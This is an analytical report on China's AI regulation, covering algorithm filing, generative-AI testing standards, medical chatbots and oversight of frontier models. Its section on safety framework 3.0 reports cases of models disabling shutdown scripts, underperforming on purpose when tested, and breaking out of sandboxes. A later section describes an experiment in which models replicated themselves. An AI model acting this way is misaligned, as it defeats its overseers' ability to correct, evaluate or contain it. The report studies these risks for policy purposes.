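The Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. According to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, the Provisions cover algorithms that generate, personalise, rank, or search and filter content, and algorithms that make scheduling decisions, such as which driver gets an order.

A company has to file if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. An earlier CAC rule applies this description to forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and mini-programs, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can get people to take part in a particular activity. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, lawyers at Guantao, advise companies to interpret the description broadly, because any service that gives information to the public might qualify.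 The CAC seems to interpret it broadly too. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) says that in practice all public-facing AI services must file, including chatbots and image generators.

Under Article 24, a company must file within ten working days of starting the service. Guangzhou's official guide to filing lists four main documents: a signed commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm safety, a security self-assessment and a text for publication. The company must report any later change within ten working days, and if it ends the service, it must cancel the filing within twenty.

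The public sees only a small part of what the company submits:

| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Names of the algorithm, company and product; type of algorithm; main purpose; filing number | Everyone |
| Identity documents of the legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm | Regulator |
| Data sources, model design and risk controls | Regulator |
| Security self-assessment | Regulator |
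| Monthly active users, settings for personalisation, protection of minors | Regulator |

The CAC provides seven templates for the self-assessment, depending on the type of algorithm. For example, a company with a personalised news feed has to explain how it keeps the content diverse, and a company with a chatbot has to cover the security of its model and data. The CAC publishes new registry entries in batches, as Word documents, and offers no way to search them. Anyone who wants to study the registry has to download and combine the files.

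### How the registry grew in 2023

The Provisions on Deep Synthesis, in force since January 2023, extended filing to services that generate text, speech, music, images or virtual people. They also cover "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind such services. If a video app uses another company's voice generator, both companies may have to file.

The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services followed in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, again only for services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures call everyone a "provider", from the developer of a model to a company that builds an app on it. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* criticises this because app makers must prevent discrimination when selecting training data, even if they use another company's model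 and have never seen its data. These companies now need only a lighter local registration instead of the full filing, but the wording of their duties hasn't changed.

Generative AI soon made up most of the registry. By November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. Generative AI services accounted for 67.3% of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20%. Three-quarters of the organisations had filed only one algorithm, while Tencent had filed 33.

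The 2023 measures also require providers to label AI-generated content. More detailed labelling measures and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. The standard covers explicit labels, which users can see or hear, and implicit ones, which are hidden in the file's data. Pi and colleagues report that officials added labelling to the existing registration procedures. Patients can learn from a label that no doctor wrote a health chatbot's answer, but not how likely the answer is to be wrong.

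### The tests for a generative AI service

A company that adapts an open model with medical texts and offers it to the public as a health chatbot would normally test the service against GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for filing. Companies including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to write it, so its drafters knew what developers could realistically do.

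The standard lists 31 risks, nearly all of which concern harmful content rather than what a model can do. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include calls to overthrow the state, the promotion of terrorism, and false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as the right to privacy. The remaining two, which apply to services with higher safety needs, including medical information, are answers that seriously contradict scientific knowledge or mainstream views and answers that contain no serious error but don't help the user.

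The company first checks a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or harmful information, the company is not allowed to use the source. It repeats the check after collecting the data and then filters everything. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 items, and software checks at least 10% of the total.

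The company must also respect copyright and have a legal basis for using personal information. If it relies on consent to use sensitive information, such as medical records, each person must give separate consent for that use. The people who label the data can't also review the labels for the same task, and Beijing's draft inspection guide for AI devices has a similar rule.

Next, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and updates them at least once a month. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second group covers subjects such as China's political system, history, religion and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. A specialised service may leave out subjects it doesn't deal with, but it must then refuse questions about them, so a health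 chatbot might decline to discuss Chinese history.

| Check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
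| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Meeting these thresholds is weak evidence that a chatbot gives good medical advice. The standard requires at least 20 questions for each of the two risks that apply to medical services. A company that writes the minimum would have 40 such questions among its 2,000, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. A chatbot that failed all 20 and passed the rest would still score 98%. The standard also calls for technical measures to improve accuracy and for protection suited to the risks of medical services, but it sets no minimum accuracy for medical answers.

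The standard makes no allowance for chance either. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would reach 90% in about one in six samples of 1,000 questions. Device trials reduce this problem by requiring a result well above the target.

### Provincial and national review

The company submits its application to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes it on to the national office. The application includes the usual registry information, along with the service agreement, the labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The standard recommends at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week.

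An ordinary algorithm filing takes place online and, according to Pi and colleagues, involves mainly a procedural check. For a generative model, the company also deals directly with the local CAC office, which may consult with the company and test the model several times. No rule explicitly provides for this part of the process.

Once a service or app is running, its provider must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

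The latest notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the totals at the end of October 2026. The earlier figures come from MLex and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The national office completed 133 filings in September and October, or more than three per working day. That pace leaves it little time for its own tests unless it has a large staff or automates them. The reviews aren't necessarily superficial, though, because provincial offices do much of the preparation.

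The totals also partly reflect local subsidies. ChinaTalk found that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its maximum reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Some companies may therefore file a model mainly for the money.

### Filing or licence?

Lawyers disagree about whether filing is a form of record-keeping or licensing, because the rules and the practice support different answers. Article 24 lets a company file after its service has started, which is consistent with record-keeping. The generative AI measures rely on this procedure and do not call it a licence.

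The CAC also has a legal reason not to call filing a licence. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, ministries can't create licences through their own rules. An authority that refuses a licence must also give written reasons and explain how to appeal. If the CAC openly treated filing as licensing, companies could question its power to do so and demand these protections.

In practice, though, a company has to wait for the CAC's approval before launching a new chatbot. Pi and colleagues describe filing as "pre-market approval" and say that companies that don't complete it may be unable to launch their services, or may have to withdraw them and pay fines. Some app stores now ask for a filing number before they list an app.

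Private companies had begun to act as gatekeepers even before the generative AI measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The store told developers they lacked a required licence, but MIIT, not the CAC, issues the licence it mentioned. A cautious store can thus impose stricter requirements than the written rules do.

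The full filing for generative AI is therefore effectively a licence, because the CAC can withhold a filing number and the company has to wait for it. The argument that filing is only record-keeping is more convincing for ordinary algorithms and for apps that register locally.

A filing number doesn't protect a company from later penalties. The AI developer Zhipu warned investors that regulators might not always find it compliant, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

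### Which medical products have to file

A nodule detector used inside a hospital doesn't need a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and neither does a language model that only staff use, because they can't influence public opinion. A health chatbot open to the public must be filed or registered, because the CAC interprets the requirement broadly to cover any AI service that informs the public.

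| Product | Likely CAC procedure |
|---|---|
| Nodule detector used by radiologists | None |
| Hospital's patient app that uses a filed model unchanged | Local registration |
| Public health chatbot with its own or an adapted model | Algorithm filing and generative AI filing |
| Generative model supplied to other companies' public health apps | Probably an algorithm filing as a technical supporter |

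Few hospitals appear in the registry. ChinaTalk found five AI medical assistants deployed by public hospitals among more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. It does not name them, but describes them as chatbots for customer service and general questions. Most of the hospitals that adopted DeepSeek models probably use them only internally, although some patient services may be listed under the names of technology companies.

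The published entry for an assistant of this kind identifies the service and its operator, but not which patients the service suits or how often it is wrong. The NMPA's public records are more useful to a doctor. For example, the Beijing city government's list of certificates includes DEEPVESSEL FFR, which uses a CT scan to estimate how much a narrowed artery reduces blood flow to the heart. According to its entry, trained staff may use it for patients with stable coronary disease before an invasive examination, but it isn't suitable for acute chest pain. The entry also recommends further studies of patients with results between 0.75 and 0.85, close to the usual cut-off for treatment.

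The two regulators also require different evidence:

| Subject | CAC: public chatbot | NMPA: Class III software |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Harmful content, copyright and consent | Range of patients, hospitals and machines; quality of doctors' labels |
| Main test | Harmful content and wrongful refusals | Missed disease and false alarms, usually in a clinical trial |
| Users | Number of users, protection of minors, complaints | Medical staff and the patients the product suits |
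| Major update | Company repeats its own assessment and reports changed information | Regulator must approve the change |

A health chatbot that also analyses heart traces might need to satisfy both regulators. The company could reuse little of its clinical evidence for the CAC, because a trial wouldn't show how the chatbot responds to political questions.

### How the 2023 generative AI rules became milder

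The CAC's April 2023 draft required training data to be accurate and diverse. It also required all sources of that data to comply with China's information controls and reflect "core socialist values", according to The Star. Chinese developers often built on open models such as Meta's Llama, which was trained on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia that contain material censored in China. Starting again without data from the wider internet would have delayed them by months.

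The final text mainly regulates the content that services provide to the public. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* says the data quality rules changed from obligations into guidelines. Providers must take effective measures to improve their data, but they no longer have to guarantee its quality. The final text also exempts scientific research and industrial applications, which the draft had covered.

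Lobbying by companies was probably not the only reason for the change. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, quoted by The Star, said that China doesn't want strict rules to discourage companies from innovating.

The CAC did keep the power to inspect, and under Article 19 officials can require a provider to explain its data sources, labelling rules and algorithms. The 2025 standard then restored some control over training data in a form that companies could manage. A developer can use a website that contains some banned material if that material makes up no more than 5% of a sample from the site and the developer filters the data before training. This suggests that the CAC still cared about training data in 2023 but had no workable test for it until 2025.

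The CAC took a similar approach to companion chatbots. In draft rules from December 2025, it again called for training only on government-approved information, and it told companies to create emotional profiles of users so they could help those at risk of self-harm. Analysts told The Star that some provisions could be technically difficult to follow. The rules took effect in July 2026, and one of the services that completed filing that autumn offers humanlike interaction.

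### The comparison with Britain

In Britain, by contrast, central government bodies use an algorithm register to tell the public about their own algorithms, and they do not need an entry approved before using a system.

In a study presented in June 2026, Pi and colleagues compared the two registers' aims, legal basis, scope, information requirements and procedures for publication and updates. They read 26 official documents, including laws, templates and instructions, and analysed the entries that each country had published.

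| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Mainly private companies | Central government and some other public bodies |
| Published entries by 2025 | 5,822 | About 80 |
| Official review before use | Yes | No |
| Public information | Brief summary | Detailed record, including data and risks |
| Penalty for not registering | Yes | No |

British entries can be much more informative. The entry for a domestic abuse tool from the Hampshire and Thames Valley police, for instance, describes the tool's data and lists 46 risk factors. But the police never added the impact assessment they had promised, and people learned from other sources that the police had put the tool on hold. Even a detailed entry can therefore become inaccurate.

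The paper concludes that registries can do more than inform the public. China's registry helps officials see who is developing AI and control access to the market, and the CAC can add new requirements to it without building another system. The evidence for the last point is strong, since the registry has expanded from recommendation algorithms to synthetic media, chatbots and labelling within a few years.

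The study provides less evidence about how well officials control the market, because it examined how the registers are supposed to work. Its stated limitations include being unable to observe how Chinese officials check technical submissions or whether they have the capacity to do so.

### Checks after launch

Companies are supposed to keep their entries up to date, but the CAC's figures suggest that they rarely report changes. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded changed information for only one of the more than 1,100 generative AI services already on its list. Chinese developers release new versions of their models much more often than that. ChinaTalk found that only a few had ever refiled after an update, and that was in 2022 and 2023.

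The standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update. If the company doesn't also file the new version, the CAC may hold test results for a model no longer in use. In its introduction to the translated standard, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

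The CAC acts against services after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree.

This campaign shows that the CAC can find and punish many offenders, but it doesn't show that the CAC uses the filed information to do so. The 14,000 products are more than six times the number of generative AI services and apps on its two lists. Many had therefore probably never filed, unless the CAC counted small items such as individual chatbot characters as products. Officials most likely found the unfiled products through complaints, searches and app stores, since the registry doesn't list them.

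## How China supervises frontier models

The tests for a generative AI filing mostly measure what a chatbot tells the public. People also worry that frontier models could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, or could escape their developer's control. As of late 2026, no publicly known binding Chinese rule requires developers to test for these dangers before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Officials have discussed all of these dangers in guidance that companies may legally ignore.

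### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding the law's first article on AI. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some committee members, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to address AI's rapid development.

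Most of the new Article 20 concerns state support for AI. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the state will back basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and encourage the use of AI to protect networks. The article also calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't turn these into duties for developers. It doesn't specify which risks a company should assess, when to assess them or what result would be unacceptable. CSET, which translated the amended law, considers the language on state support for AI the most notable change.

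The higher fines matter more to a developer. The maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that fails to protect its systems rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million if the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan in the worst cases. These fines could apply if hackers stole users' data from a developer with poor security. But they are small for a large AI company. If a model cost 500 million yuan to train, a fine of 2 million would be 0.4% of the training cost.

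The law also now covers any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas the only foreign activity it covered before was attacks on China's critical infrastructure. The authorities may impose sanctions when the consequences are serious. The law could apply to a foreign group that uses an AI model to attack a Chinese company.

The law covers a developer's networks during training as well as after release, so it applies earlier than the CAC's filing does. But it regulates network security, not the model's abilities, so a company could comply fully and still release a model that is very good at writing malware.

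### The AI law that China is still drafting

A general AI law could fill this gap, but no official draft is public. In a legislative plan published on 11 May 2026, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. It told the relevant bodies to carry out research and drafting, with a review "as circumstances permit" ("视情安排审议"), according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The article's headline, "Give prominence to encouraging innovation and supporting development", summarises the advice of the legal experts interviewed.

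In November, Wang Ruomeng, the state planning agency official who promised faster work on the law, described two tracks, according to Caixin. One is the basic law. The other consists of rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, together with safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle. Standards and norms for the whole life cycle could apply before training, but officials have not explained whether these would.

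Provinces and cities are also writing their own AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the magazine Liaowang, describes these laws as useful trials for national safety rules. China often tests policies locally before adopting them nationally. This method suits rules on delivery robots, for example, because a city can watch the results, but it suits frontier models less well because a company can move its training to another city and people everywhere can use the finished model.

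Scholars have been more specific than the government. In 2024 a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a proposed AI law, which CSET translated. The law would create a category of "critical AI" that includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. Developers of critical AI would have extra duties, such as regular risk assessments.

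A separate model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a "negative list" of kinds of AI that nobody could develop or provide without a permit. This is the strongest of the proposals because it would let the state stop a project before training began. Its effect would depend on what officials put on the list, since an empty or narrow list would exempt most frontier models from the permit requirement.

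Caixin reported in October 2026 that scholars at Zhejiang University had also written a proposal. None of these texts is legally binding. They show that Chinese lawyers know how to write rules for advanced models, so a shortage of ideas doesn't explain the lack of such rules.

### Three versions of the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of frontier risks. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance and has revised the framework every September since.

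Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, lists risks and matches them with technical measures and wider policies, as the first version did. It also adds principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it and find that it goes much deeper than the first version on open models, effects on jobs and society, and catastrophic risks.

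Version 2.0 acknowledges that extremists might use AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Its main answer is to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data, which happens before the CAC's filing begins. To guard against loss of control, it recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that systems have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

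Its advice on open models is much weaker. Criminals could retrain such a model to build a malicious one, and a flaw in the original could spread to every product based on it. The only proposed response is to assess more carefully how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying but consider the discussion of these risks significant because the government had generally supported open models.

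Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. A state cyberspace research academy, the CAC's data and technology centre, companies and research institutes helped write it.

Version 3.0 pays much more attention to AI agents. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee describes models that may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It gives examples from industry reports:

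- A model that received an order to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
- A model that noticed it was being tested deliberately performed worse or concealed what it had done.
- A model that wanted a better test score broke out of its isolated environment and entered real outside systems.

These examples show that Chinese officials closely follow research on loss of control. But the examples come from published reports, so they aren't evidence that any Chinese agency has found such behaviour in its own tests.

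The preface also mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. TC260 writes that progress may become faster than people can predict or control, and calls for vigilance. In cybersecurity, the committee expects AI to let unskilled attackers carry out complex attacks by giving orders in ordinary language. It also describes agents that decide on their own to attack while pursuing a legitimate goal. For example, an agent asked to find a document might break into a database.

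One appendix contains a separate framework for managing the risks of agents, and another explains how to grade risks. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people use it. A general-purpose agent with millions of users would presumably rate high on intelligence and number of users, even if most people used it only for simple tasks such as booking train tickets.

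The committee's general principles describe promoting innovation as the "first priority" ("第一要务") and preventing risks as the starting point and aim of governance. They favour regulatory sandboxes and tolerance for mistakes, but also call for prompt measures against risks to national security and human survival. A regulator could use these principles to justify either delaying a model's release or allowing it.

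### How guidance can become binding

Companies don't have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), describes it as a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise AI products. In the Chinese interview, which 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprinted, Wen compares it to a ruler for measuring companies. The interviewer adds that version 3.0 sets "red lines" for downloading and using open models. Because the framework has no penalties, these red lines depend on officials' willingness to enforce them through some other rule.

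China has already turned part of the framework into binding rules. Four months after the first version came out, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

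But labelling was easy to regulate, because a regulator can see whether a video has a label and adding one costs the company little. A mandatory test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would need secret questions, expert graders and an agreed limit on the knowledge a model may contain. It could also delay the release of a model on which a company had spent hundreds of millions of yuan.

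Other rules from 2026, such as the measures on companion chatbots, cover narrower problems. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry digest from a national engineering centre, also reports a voluntary pact from July on how AI agents handle personal data. Both matter for users' safety and privacy, but neither is aimed at cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control.

### What applies at each stage

The table compares the main instruments for a company that trains a frontier model in China. The answers are interpretations of the published texts.

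| Instrument | Binding? | When it applies | Tests for cyber, biological or loss-of-control risk | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Yes | Whenever the company runs a network | None | No approval needed |
| 2026 AI ethics measures | Yes | Before research or development | No set tests | The company's committee, with an expert panel for some projects |
| Generative AI filing | Yes | Before public release | None required; the tests mainly concern content | The CAC |
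| Safety framework 3.0 | No | All stages | Describes the risks but can't compel tests | Nobody |
| Companies' commitments | No | Mainly development and release | Some general promises to test | The company |
| General AI law | Not yet in force | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The CAC is therefore the only government body with a regular power to stop a release. It could probably refuse a filing number to a model it considered dangerous for other reasons, since it already tests models in ways that no rule explicitly describes. But it would first have to learn about the danger, and the company isn't required to look for it.

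Internal use is the least supervised stage. A developer can run a new model on its own servers for months, using it to write code and train the next model, without any filing. Often it needs approval only from its own ethics committee. This matters more as AI does more of the work in AI research, because a model could then do harm or be stolen before the public has heard of it.

A chatbot clearly counts as a public service under the generative AI measures, but model weights published for other companies to download may not. The developer of an open model usually runs a chatbot too, so the CAC will normally see some version of the model. If it later finds a serious fault, it can order the company to take the chatbot offline, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. TC260 notes in version 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't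 repair every copy.

### What companies have promised

Some Chinese developers have made voluntary commitments that go further than the law. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside companies such as OpenAI and Google. On paper, the commitments cover training as well as release, because the signatories promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

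In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work and support research on frontier safety (Singer, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025).

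The domestic commitments cover more of China's leading developers, but they are vaguer. A company that agrees to test its model by attacking it can choose the attacks, and it doesn't have to publish the results or cancel a release if the model does badly. Neither set of commitments gives outsiders the right to check compliance. The alliance has close ties to a state research academy, so officials can informally pressure a company that breaks its commitments, but such pressure would leave little public evidence.

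### Who has the expertise

Several Chinese institutions could help the state judge a frontier model. The CAC can draw on TC260, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT-CC), and its own data and technology centre. MIIT has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which studies and tests AI products.

These bodies openly acknowledge gaps. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) says that defences are still at an exploratory stage, that safety testing is becoming harder and that traditional management methods are a poor fit. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre calls for experts to check regularly for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to test the strength of safety guardrails. Wang says that these gaps urgently need filling. Wang's institution helped to write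 the framework and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness, so the statement is good evidence of limited capacity.

Under the plan described in the same report, companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would recheck some of them. Li Yangchun, of the research academy that helped to draft the framework, describes this as a combined system. It resembles financial auditing, which works when auditors are competent and independent and regulators can punish false figures, but the framework can't create such penalties itself.

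TC260 also relies on companies to write its guidance. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group helped write its *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide on the safe use of AI, as did technical centres under the health, education and emergency ministries. This gives officials access to people who understand the newest models, but it also gives those companies a say in how demanding the guidance is.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute, probably has the most relevant experience because it builds advanced models and studies their dangers. Its researcher Wang Yingchun described version 2.0 of the framework in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to China Daily, Wang called the new version a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. The CAC therefore hears from people who take loss of control seriously and is willing to publish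 their views.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's nearest counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. It is a network of existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and CAICT, rather than a new agency with a large staff. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions. The association has no known power to demand access to a company's model.

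The association's international role may also shrink. In July 2026 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that this body would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Version 3.0 of the framework names the new organisation as a platform for cooperation. An organisation with many member countries could help spread standards, but a Chinese company would be unlikely to give it an unreleased model.

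### What Chinese researchers have tested

Chinese researchers have published serious tests of frontier risks, although no regulator required them. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether an AI system could copy itself without human help. A system that can do this might survive an attempt to shut it down.

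The researchers tested two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They connected each to software that let it remember earlier steps and run commands on the computer where its own files were stored. They then told the system to replicate itself and left it to plan the work, carry it out and deal with any errors. A trial counted as a success only if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

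| Model | Trials | Successful copies | Success rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10 | 5 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 9 | 90% | 55–99.7% |

The main result is that both models could copy themselves. The test doesn't prove that Qwen was better at it, because the ranges in the last column (a standard calculation from the number of trials) overlap. Both were fairly small models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable.

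The experiment is evidence of one ability that an escape would need, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model would escape in practice. The researchers asked the model to copy itself and supplied the files, computing power and permissions. A model in a well-run data centre would have to obtain all of these and get past people trying to stop it.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and self-replication. For each area, it placed models in one of three zones. Green allows routine deployment with monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means the developer should suspend development or deployment.

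No model reached the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, and most were yellow for manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone. The tests date from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the risks of today's models, especially in cybersecurity. The method remains useful because a regulator could adopt the same zones and make a red result a reason to refuse a filing. At present, a red result would have no automatic legal effect.

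In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London. In a joint statement, reported in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the scientists warned that groups with limited skills could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They called on countries to work together against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse. Yao and Zhang are influential in China, but the statement is not a government position.

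### Possible limits on exports

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, a much more direct form of control. Officials had discussed the limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, along with tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting Chinese ones.

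China's Ministry of Commerce led discussions about limiting global access to Chinese AI models, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). The limits could cover both open and closed models. Officials were also exploring limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Nothing had been settled, and the access limits might apply only to future models or never be adopted. No later decision has come to light.

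An export limit on advanced models would require Chinese developers to stop publishing them openly. A company can block foreign users from its chatbot, but once it has published a model's weights, people can copy them anywhere. Open publication has won Chinese companies users around the world, and the government has generally supported it.

The reports rest on unnamed sources. Alibaba and ByteDance did not immediately comment, and no developer is known to have described official pressure for or against open release. So it is hard to know whether companies opposed the idea or whether some had asked for protection from foreign rivals.

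Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, interprets the episode as a sign that China, like the United States, increasingly treats its best models as strategic assets. Limits of this kind would slow the spread of dangerous abilities to foreign criminals but would not stop a Chinese user from misusing the same model. They fit a policy of protecting national advantage better than one of making models safe. They would also show that the state can hold back a release when it considers the stakes high enough.

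### The talks with the United States

China has used its strongest language on AI safety in diplomacy. Xi Jinping met Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, ten days after TC260 released version 3.0. *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account, Xi said the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. The phrase in Stan's title also appears in version 3.0, which calls for AI to remain always under human control ("始终处于人类控制之下"), so China's leaders are using the same words abroad as their technical experts use at home.

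Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". They disagreed about regulation, with Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same split in November.

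The leaders met again that month in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as separate from the two countries' competition. No written statement from the talks contained the agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026), so its exact terms are unknown.

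A channel for AI incidents could be useful even between rivals. If an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, officials could quickly explain that it was an accident. But a Chinese developer that finds a dangerous ability during internal testing has no clear duty to tell the CAC, so the Chinese government might learn of a problem, and be able to share it, only after the damage was done.

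China also risks little by talking about human control of AI while the United States refuses global rules. Xi can call for safeguards without having to accept inspections or a limit on training. An American offer of mutual checks would better test the Chinese government's sincerity, but neither country is known to have proposed them.

### Is safety rising, or do information control and growth come first?

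Frontier safety appears to be rising on the government's agenda. In two years, TC260 has gone from a general list of risks to specific descriptions of models that deceive testers, resist shutdown and attack real networks. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law professor quoted by Sheehan and Singer, considers the inclusion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0 of the framework. Sheehan and Singer also argue that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, because it leads to Chinese standards and appears during a domestic cybersecurity week, which would make it more than a diplomatic gesture.

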